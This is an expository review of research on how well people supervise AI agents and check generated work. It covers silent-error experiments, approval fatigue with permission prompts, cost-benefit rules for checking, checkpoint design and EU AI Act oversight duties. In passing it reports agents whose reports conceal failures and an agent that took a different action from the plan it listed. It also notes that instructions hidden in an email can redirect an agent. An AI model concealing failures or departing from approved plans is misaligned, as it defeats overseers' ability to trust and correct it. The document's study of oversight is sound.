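Overall, the experiment did not find that people checked more carefully after seeing the agent fail. Participants caught about four in ten silent errors whether the errors came before or after the failure that the automatic checks had exposed.

The timing may matter, though. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors (50 per cent) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when one correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues read this as a sign that a failure makes people alert only briefly and that a single success is enough to reassure them. They call the evidence suggestive because the second group had only six people.

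Another reason for caution is that the rate fell to 9 per cent. If the alertness had simply worn off, people should have returned to the level they showed before any visible failure, which was about 39 per cent. Perhaps a success after a scare reassures people more than they were at the beginning, but six people who happened to miss most errors would produce the same result. Two more catches would have raised their rate to 27 per cent. The difference did remain after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks.

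Participants improved more clearly between the two rounds. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them which of their programs were correct. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent errors in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking, which more than 90 per cent did in both rounds, but they were much more likely to recognise the error (54 per cent, up from 31). Their confidence hardly changed.

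This result is encouraging for training, and it fits Manzey and colleagues' finding that experiencing a failure changes behaviour more than a run of correct advice does. It is less informative about everyday work, where reviewers don't usually get a list of the errors they missed. Some of the improvement may also come from suspicion. One participant said that failing a task in the first round made them think there might be a trap in the questions, which is reasonable in an experiment but less natural at work.

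### Approving one command after another

Agents also ask people to judge actions, usually through permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how carefully people read these prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to use the coding agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The software changed only the text on the screen, so approving the prompt did no harm.

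Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on supervising agents, calls this by its common name, "approval fatigue", in which people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

Fatigue explains only a small part of the result. If the testers had kept up the early rate of 17 per cent throughout, about 179 of them would have stopped the command instead of 143, and more than 870 would still have let it through. The usual comparison is with the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's observers, but they caught most signals at first. Anthropic's testers mostly missed the dangerous command from the start, so shorter sessions or more breaks would not have helped much. Those who reached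 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, in which case the fall partly reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

The setting could have made the testers more careless than they would be at work. They had no files of their own to lose, and people have little reason to fear a destructive command on a computer they know is a test machine. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder than usual. It is hard to say which effect was stronger, so 13.6 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often professionals protect their own projects.

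Figures from ordinary use are consistent with this but easy to misread. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That alone is not evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe and routine. If, hypothetically, one prompt in 200 asked for something harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 per cent of them. Real users refuse more often than that reviewer would, but the approval rate doesn't show whether they refuse the harmful prompts.

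Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, a higher rate than for permission prompts. A plan comes once, before the work begins, and concerns what the user wants done, which is what they know best, whereas a permission prompt interrupts other work and may concern a command that the user would have to look up. But users often reject plans as a matter of preference, so the higher rate doesn't mean that they find more of the errors in plans than in commands.

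Many users avoid the permission prompts altogether. Automatic approval becomes more common as people gain experience with the tool. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written standing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

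Anthropic had a reason to publish the human reviewers' high failure rate, because it made the company's change of default setting look better. Anthropic was replacing the prompts with its own automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. The article also reports on sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and users who chose different settings may have been doing different work.

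The automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the human testers stopped six of those 116, or about 5 per cent. Adding human approval to the automatic check would therefore have helped very little in this test.

### Why generated work is hard to judge

Most older research on supervision studied people watching a machine act on something they could also see. The driver of a Level 2 car, for example, can see a trailer ahead even if the car doesn't slow down for it. But someone reading a generated summary of a 60-page report sees only the summary, and to check it they have to go back to the report, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

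Errors in generated work also look like the correct work around them. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took the fluent style of ChatGPT's answers, or the presence of citations, as a sign that the answers were accurate. This probably made sense when people who wrote clearly and gave sources had usually done some work, but a language model can write a clear paragraph with correctly formatted sources whether or not the sources exist. Mitchell and colleagues also note that agents' reports of their own work can mislead people by concealing failures.

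The amount of output also makes supervision difficult. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session has about four exchanges and that Claude writes an average of 2,400 words in each. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a person would need about 40 minutes to read the output of one session, not including time to check it. A person running several agents at once cannot read all of their output.

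Programmers who receive many suggestions at once skim them for certain keywords or familiar structures, according to research that Simkute and colleagues review. Simkute and colleagues compare this to stock traders who moved from making trades to monitoring a computer that made them. The traders could not follow the trades in real time, so they watched summaries instead and missed more of them. Skimming for familiar structures is a fair way to discard bad suggestions, but it misses silent errors.

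A reviewer who did not make the work also doesn't know which parts the maker worried about. Someone who writes a billing program by hand has to decide how to handle refunds, and will remember that the decision was awkward. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could read about refunds in the task description but had never had to make that decision, which may be why so many checked only in general terms. Mitchell and colleagues add that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They also describe experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed the tests.

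Finally, people who supervise an agent usually want it to finish. Monitoring was a control-room operator's job, but a person using an agent is waiting for its result, and every check delays it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's participants missed failures when they had other tasks, and users of agents nearly always have other tasks, because the reason to use an agent is to free time for them. The EU's AI Act requires people who supervise high-risk systems to stay alert to their own tendency to accept what a machine proposes. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do this at each decision.

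### Writing and pictures

There is less direct evidence about prose, and the best comes from the Boston Consulting Group experiment, in which using GPT-4 made consultants perform worse on a task beyond the model's abilities. The result reflects both how misleading the model's answers were and how well the consultants checked them, but skilled, motivated people clearly let wrong analysis through.

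Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without looking closely. One said that discovering an AI system had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to check things. Others described reading only the visible result, or having long exchanges with a chatbot that consisted of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had gone wrong. The interviews suggest that accepting text unread feels much the same as accepting code unread, but the group was small and people can only recall the lapses they eventually noticed.

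Checking prose could be harder or easier than checking code, depending on what the reader knows. A programmer who thinks of the right test gets a definite answer within seconds. A press officer who doubts a date in a press release about an exhibition has to find someone who knows it, and the release may contain thirty such facts. But a curator who has spent two years preparing the exhibition will notice a wrong opening date immediately, without a test.

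Doctors get to know their patients partly by writing their medical records, so they may lose some of that knowledge if software does the writing. Simkute and colleagues cite research suggesting that doctors may then become detached from their patients' histories and need extra time to work out what the records leave out.

None of these studies tested people on generated pictures. A person can take in a whole picture within a second or two, unlike a long text, so the volume of output matters less, but people may mistake a glance for a check. A museum employee who looks at a generated cutaway drawing of a steam engine can see straight away that it is attractive and that it shows a steam engine. The employee may not realise that an engineer needs to check whether the valves are in the right place. Asking "does this look right?" resembles the general checks in the coding experiment, while asking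 "are there four valves, and does steam reach both sides of the piston?" resembles the targeted ones. It would be reasonable to expect the same difference in results, but someone would have to test it.

### Losing the skill to check

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's warning about lost skills to AI agents. They write that supervision takes knowledge, critical judgement and attention, and that long use of automated systems weakens all three. If developers then train new models on users' approvals, the training data could include careless ones.

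The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is early. Mitchell and colleagues point to research on the loss of skill and intuition after regular use of automation, and to initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. The essay finding doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill, because people who do less of the work would be expected to show less brain activity of certain kinds at the time. A lasting loss would have to show up later, when the same people write or check an essay without help.

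One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Another called this a trade-off, since people who avoid AI tools would fall behind those who use them. Self-reports don't show whether skills have really declined or people only feel out of practice, a feeling that may disappear after a week of working by hand.

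The coding experiment offers a limited test of whether using agents quickly erodes people's ability to check them. People who often delegated long tasks caught about as many silent errors as people who rarely did. However, with only 36 participants, the comparison could reliably detect only a large difference, and heavy users may have started out more skilled. The comparison also showed no benefit from experience with agents, which is some evidence against the idea that people learn to supervise them simply by using them.

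How much a loss of skill would matter depends on how much supervision relies on skill, and there the experiment is clearer.

| Python skill, by participants' own rating | Participants | Silent errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 17% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57% |

The groups at either end are tiny, so the exact figures are unreliable. But if the pattern holds, a programmer who slipped from advanced to intermediate would miss noticeably more errors. The programmer might not realize it, because less experienced participants' confidence ratings were not correspondingly lower.

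### When people supervise better

The same table also shows that expertise helps, though even the advanced programmers missed more than two in five silent errors. Anthropic's much larger study of 400,000 sessions found a similar pattern. A model used each transcript to rate how well the user knew the task, from novice to expert, and then assessed whether the session had succeeded. The researchers counted a success as verified only if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code or the user's confirmation.

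| | Novice | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success in sessions that ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Troubled sessions that failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

The sessions compared were of the same kind and value and from the same month, so the difference is not just that experts choose easier jobs. Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels. The expertise that mattered was knowledge of the subject. An accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow would count as an expert on that script. People in other occupations succeeded at coding tasks almost as often as software engineers.

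These results are weaker evidence about how well people catch errors than they seem. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify and by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Someone who supervised carefully would therefore score as more expert, so it is unsurprising that the experts' sessions went better. The measure of success could also miss errors, because a program with a silent error passes its tests and could count as a verified success. Experts also have far more to check because they give the agent more to do. In a typical session, it produces 3,200 words of output per prompt for experts and about 600 for novices. The study does show that people who understand a task recover better when something visibly goes wrong.

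Expertise is also narrow. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experts relied too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, for example when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Colleagues could easily trust a senior engineer's review in one language because of a good record in another.

**Higher stakes** seem to make people more careful, at least by their own account. Several people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they wouldn't use AI output directly for important work but readily accepted it when little depended on it or when they were in a hurry. One participant in the experiment said the tasks felt unimportant and not worth much effort. If that was common, both the coding experiment and Anthropic's test with paid testers understate how well people check work that matters to them.

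Adjusting effort to the stakes is sensible, but it only works if people can tell in advance where the stakes are high. A permission prompt for a harmful deletion looks like the forty harmless prompts before it. Anthropic reports that testers missed most dangerous commands, but in the same article it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The two are compatible because the low refusal rate comes from people clicking through a stream of requests, which is a different activity from deciding to examine one important change.

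Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated while people remain involved. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article on the report, states that AI writes more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes in September 2026 still needed a person to steer or contribute. Agents handled 11.9 per cent of changes entirely, up from 7.5 per cent in April, and a person checks every change before release.

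The 88 per cent measures participation, not how many errors anyone caught. It includes changes that an engineer largely redesigned and changes where the engineer supplied a missing detail. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* would all have counted as involved, since they prompted the agent, ran the checks and handed in the result. Still, someone who has steered the work along the way should know more about it than someone who first sees it at the end, and the experiments on partial automation found that people who kept some control stayed more aware of what was happening.

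A count of the errors that reach users would be better evidence. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that Google's chief executive cited a one-third reduction in rollbacks, in which developers restore an earlier version of a program after a bug or another problem. If engineers had stopped reviewing properly while AI took over the writing, rollbacks would probably have risen. But the figure is Google's claim about itself, and better models could have reduced errors without any change in how well people catch them. Rollbacks also don't count errors that nobody has noticed yet.

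Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, describe a case of careful review at Google. An agent worked unattended for 11 hours to make a large program run faster, and the engineers who reviewed its proposals released two and rejected four. That is a far higher rejection rate than for permission prompts, but the conditions also made careful review much easier. The reviewers had only six separate proposals to consider in a morning, nearly 17,000 automatic tests to help them, and a clear measure of success in the program's speed. They were also writing a public demonstration of a new model, which gave them a strong reason to be careful. An agent that ran every night on every project would produce many more proposals to review.

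## How can supervision be set task by task?

Google's engineers could examine an agent's six proposals carefully because there were so few. An organisation can also limit how much people have to check by deciding, for each kind of task and each risky action within it, whether a person should review it. One level of supervision for the whole system would not suit every task, because the same agent may rename a folder, draft a letter and pay an invoice within an hour. The decision depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, whether anyone can undo it, how much effort a check takes and how well it catches errors.

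Supervisors may also need to check an agent's actions separately from its output. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, points out that the effects of an action may never appear in the finished code. If an agent uploads a customer list to an outside website while testing a program, even a careful review of the code might not reveal it.

### When a check is worth its cost

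The inequality for the museum's press releases works for any task. With *p* for the chance of an error, *d* for the chance that a check catches it, *c* for the cost of the check and *L* (*H* in the museum's case) for the loss if the error gets through, checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The rule compares the expected loss without a check, *p* × *L*, with the expected loss with one, *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Suppose a check takes one minute (*c*) and catches 80 per cent of errors (*d*), and an error that gets through takes 200 minutes to fix (*L*). If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong (*p*), the check saves 1.6 minutes of fixing on average, so it is worth the minute it takes. If 0.1 per cent are wrong, it saves only about ten seconds and is not worth doing. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above *c* / (*d* × *L*), which here is 0.625 per cent.

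Other papers use similar rules. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability estimates, uses the standard cost-loss model, which assumes that a check prevents the whole loss. If the chance of a fault is 30 per cent, a check is worth doing when it costs 20 per cent of the loss, but not when it costs 40 per cent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after a review, including any that the reviewer introduces. If 0.5 per cent of entries are still wrong after review, reviewing a system that gets only 0.4 per cent wrong makes the results worse, even if the review is free. The paper also shows that no single confidence threshold is best for every entry in a document. A wrong bank account number on an invoice costs far more than a misspelt street name, so the account number is worth checking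 at a confidence level that would be acceptable for the street name.

The rule treats *d* as fixed, but people find more errors if they look for longer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*),

where *κ* is the average time needed to find an error that is there. In his example, *κ* is five minutes, an error takes ten minutes to fix if the worker finds it, and it costs 600 minutes if nobody does. Checking pays only if the error rate is above about 0.85 per cent. At an error rate of 2 per cent the best checking time is about four minutes, and at 10 per cent it is about twelve.

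In both cases, 0.85 per cent of outputs go out with an error, because a worker who checks optimally stops when further checking is no longer worth the time. A better model therefore saves this worker time without improving the finished work, until the model is good enough to need no checking. Making errors easier to find does improve the work. For example, if linking each figure to its source halved *κ*, the share of errors that got through would also halve. These results depend on the assumed search curve, and Lijo has not tested them on people.

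*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, also treats the effort of checking as more important than the error rate. Software that copies names and amounts from forms can pay for itself even if a person checks every entry, since comparing two numbers is quicker than finding and typing them. Where checking takes nearly as long as making the decision, as it does in much legal or medical judgement, full review removes most of the benefit. The paper advises firms to ask vendors whether a system flags its own doubtful answers and whether a reader can trace its citations. It also advises them to run the same input three times during a trial and check whether the cited passages exist.

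### Where the rule misleads

The rule requires a value for *p*, which users rarely have. A model's average error rate does not show how its error rate differs between easy and hard tasks, as the example of 100 weekly tasks showed. According to Lijo, a user needs to check about 3/*q* outputs without finding an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate on one kind of task is below *q*. For the break-even rate of 0.625 per cent, that is about 480 outputs. If the checks catch only 80 per cent of errors, it is about 600, because some outputs that pass will contain an error the checker missed.

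Confidence scores do not fully solve this problem, because high confidence in each part of a document does not mean equally high confidence in the whole. If a letter contains 30 facts and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one is wrong.

When *p* is uncertain, overestimating it is usually safer than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, a worker who underestimates the error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall because of the extra errors. A worker who overestimates it tenfold loses only seven minutes. Lijo also had an AI model review briefs containing nine figures each. When told that the drafts were wrong ten times less often than they were, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. When told the true error rate,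 it let none through. Human reviewers may respond differently.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method for choosing which outputs to check without assuming an error rate. It uses the system's confidence scores and the results of earlier checks, and is meant to keep errors within a set limit with as few checks as possible. The guarantee depends on the auditor correcting every error in the outputs they check, but the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* corrected errors 39 per cent of the time.

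If the one-minute check catches 39 per cent of errors instead of 80, it saves only 0.78 minutes per task at an error rate of 1 per cent, which is less time than it takes. That justifies dropping the check, but not leaving the task unprotected, because errors would still waste an average of two minutes per task. The rule compares one check with no check, but an organisation usually has other options. The table compares some of them, again with *p* = 1 per cent and *L* = 200 minutes.

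| Arrangement | Minutes spent on each task | Average loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| A person's check that catches 80% | 1 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| A person's check that catches 39% | 1 | 1.22 | 2.22 |
| An automatic check that catches 89% | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| No check, but an undo function that cuts the loss to 10 minutes | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The 89 per cent figure is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's automatic check blocked. The table leaves out the time people would lose to the check's false alarms. It also overstates the benefit of the undo function, because somebody has to notice an error while it can still be undone. If people noticed only half of the errors in time, the average loss would be 1.05 minutes, which is still less than the total for the careful check.

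**Rare disasters** are the most dangerous case for a rule based on averages. Suppose an agent could destroy a customer database that would take 500,000 minutes of work to rebuild. If the chance is one in a million per task, the one-minute check saves 0.4 minutes on average and isn't worth doing. If the chance is one in 100,000, the check saves four minutes and is worth doing. It would take roughly 300,000 tasks without a failure to tell the two apart by testing. Averaging also gives one ruinous loss the same weight as many small losses with the same total, though a firm might survive only the small ones. For actions that could cause such a loss, a backup, a spending limit or compulsory approval is a better safeguard than an estimate of *p*.

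The person who skips a check also often does not bear the loss, as Lijo notes. A developer who approves a command unread saves a few seconds, but a customer may lose their records. If users consider only the consequences for themselves, they will check too little, so the organisation has to set *L* for everyone affected.

### Reversibility and other properties of an action

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on generative models that write and defend software, uses five properties to decide how far to automate an action: how severe the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether an independent test can verify the result, whether an attacker could influence what the system reads, and how much time there is for review. The paper ranks reversibility as the most important because it "converts an error into a cost". If a competent person would need more time to review an action than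 is available, the designer has to either automate it without case-by-case approval or not automate it. Bainbridge reached much the same conclusion about plants that can fail within seconds.

When an attacker may be involved, *p* is no longer a stable property of the task. An agent may summarise 10,000 ordinary emails correctly and still follow an instruction hidden in the next one. Its record on the ordinary emails is almost no help in estimating that risk.

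The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including reversibility and the number of people an error could affect. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier, so low scores on other dimensions can't average it out. This is sensible for an agent that could do one terrible thing, but the tier applies to the whole agent. An agent that mostly reads files but can also make payments receives the strictest controls for both. Scoring each action separately would limit those controls to the payments.

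Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) regarded writing, deleting and system-level changes as risky, but also considered the possible consequences and whether they could reverse them. The paper suggests that permission prompts show whether the user can roll back the action, and how. Users could then quickly approve a change to a backed-up file and save their attention for one with no backup.

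### Designing agents that people can supervise

Setting supervision by task reduces the number of checks but doesn't make people better at the remaining ones. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agent design makes people worse at checking. They say developers build agents to show their own processing and measure success by speed and completed tasks, while users bear most of the duty to prevent harm. They want developers to treat the mental demands of supervision as seriously as an agent's abilities, and employers to protect their staff's attention and skills.

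Their proposals mostly adapt research on older automation and decision aids. The last column relates each one to the checking rule.

| Proposal | How it works | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The person records their own view before seeing the agent's, or has to name an assumption behind the approval | Raises *d*, but also *c* |
| Help in regaining awareness | The interface directs attention to the important parts of what the agent has done | Raises *d* and may lower *c* |
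| Batch review | The agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together | Lowers *c* and may raise *d* |
| Planted errors | The employer inserts known errors and counts how many the reviewer catches | Measures *d* |
| Breaks, shifts and rotation | People stop, or move between tasks with and without AI | Keeps *d* from falling during long sessions |
| Practice | People regularly do the underlying task without AI | Keeps *d* from falling over the years |
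| Separate roles | The reviewer does not benefit from the agent's work being approved | Removes a reason to approve |

Employers could estimate *d*, the number they are least likely to have, by planting errors for reviewers to catch. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50, *d* is probably between a quarter and a half, provided that the planted errors resemble the real ones. Planted errors might also help train reviewers, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* caught more errors after learning which ones they had missed. Aviation has long done something similar. Sellen and Horvitz describe how instructors routinely inject faults into simulator sessions so that pilots practise diagnosing problems as well as flying by hand. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff.

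Sellen and Horvitz also suggest reversing the roles, so that the machine monitors the person, as a spelling checker does. People then keep their skills and don't have to watch for rare errors. But they also keep most of the work, so this suits tasks that people want to do themselves or in which practice is valuable.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the argument that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They also dispute the argument that better-aligned models will make supervision unnecessary, saying that it relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. The checking rule supports this second argument more than they allow. As *p* falls, checking stops being worthwhile for more low-stakes tasks, and continuing to check them wastes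 attention. The argument is much weaker for actions with a very large *L*, because checking them can be worthwhile even when *p* is small.

The paper proposes these measures without testing them, so the evidence for them has to come from other studies.

### Friction that people switch off

The main practical objection to deliberate friction is that it takes time and people get rid of it. A 30-second question before each of 100 daily approvals would take 50 minutes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes through a setting called "YOLO mode". Otherwise, they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

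The prompts also often showed a command instead of its effect on the user's files, so a request to run a setup script looked routine even though approving it authorised any code in the script. Adding friction to such a prompt would make people spend longer on a decision they lack the information to make.

Friction may also have the least effect on the people who need it most. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of six designers, one participant rejected the friction outright and, without it, copied the AI's output word for word. Another compared the friction to a game. Six people are too few to show how common either reaction is, but the study gives a reason not to leave friction entirely up to users.

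The largest test of friction among these studies found that it can help if the question is well chosen. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group identified an assumption behind the plan, a second considered how the result would change if one step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The group asked only about assumptions relied least on faulty AI output, and the question did not add to their mental effort. Asking both questions did not help more. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so their opinions would have been a poor guide to which question to keep.

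### Fewer and better-placed checkpoints

Designers can also improve the timing of checks instead of adding questions to them. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents. When the result looked wrong, most participants went back to the beginning to look for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it repeated everything after that point. Checking every step would avoid this repeated work, but one participant said they would then rather do the task themselves.

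Zhou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that places checkpoints to minimise the person's expected total time. It weighs the time for each check against the time needed to find an error and redo the work. Early checkpoints help by limiting how much work a mistake can spoil, which makes *L* smaller in the checking rule.

In a test of the method, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the algorithm used an assumed accuracy of 87.5 to 93 per cent per step. At that accuracy, about a third of tasks would finish without an error. With the algorithm's checkpoints, participants took an average of 229 seconds per task, 13.5 per cent less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end.

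| Where the error occurred | Change in total time with intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Each check was also 38 per cent quicker, because people had only the latest steps to review, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checkpoints. However, many regarded online shopping as trivial and expected few checks there, even though the agent made more errors per step in shopping than in the other tasks.

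The experiment measured time, and people could usually recognise its errors once they looked. Even so, in 5 of the 40 trials in the earlier observation study, participants failed to identify an existing error. The main experiment also did not compare the checkpoints with approving every step. It is therefore good evidence against leaving everything to one final check, but weaker evidence about how many checks are best. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include compulsory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

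Approving a plan is the earliest possible checkpoint, and users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plan approval as one way to reduce fatigue, since it replaces approval of each step. But an agent can depart from an approved plan without anyone noticing. The most frequent error in Zhou and colleagues' observation study was that the agent listed one action and took another. In one case, it listed 4 July as the start of a trip but selected 9 July on screen. Plan approval therefore works best with a check of the result or limits on what the agent can do.

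Narrower standing permissions are one such limit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. With an ordinary prompt, that click gave the agent unrestricted use of a tool. The paper's alternative limited each permission to a specific boundary, such as a set of files, so that a hasty click did less damage. The study was small, but this approach reduces *L* instead of trying to raise *d*, so it doesn't depend on people changing their habits.

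### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act also sets supervision by use. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and requires their makers to design them so that people can supervise them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the current text, lists what the people assigned to this must be able to do, as appropriate to the system:

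- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also prohibits anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. If each person caught 60 per cent of false matches and their errors were independent, the two together would catch 84 per cent. They would catch fewer if the same resemblance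 misled both.

Article 14 requires supervision to suit the system's risks, "level of autonomy and context of use", but it doesn't define any levels. The Act's definition of an AI system, quoted in a guide by the law firm CMS (2026), mentions "varying levels of autonomy" but doesn't list them either. A maker therefore can't meet the requirement by declaring its product Level 2 or Level 3. Article 14 lists what supervisors must be able to do, but sets no minimum for how many errors they catch.

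These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Commission, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, affects many more users of generative AI. Organisations that publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was involved. According to TrustArc, a privacy compliance company, they are exempt if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exemption covers only text. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that organisations must label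 deepfakes, including realistic generated images, though the requirements are lighter for artistic works.

The Commission's July 2026 guidelines interpret the exemption strictly. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the review must be substantive rather than cursory, and any material change by AI after a person has signed off the text cancels the exemption. The guidelines define public interest broadly, including cultural developments open to public debate, so the rule could cover some of a museum's press releases. If the museum takes editorial responsibility, an employee can publish a generated release without a label after checking its facts, but not after choosing a draft by its headline and leaving the rest unread. Both ways of working received the same rating on each of the three scales compared earlier.
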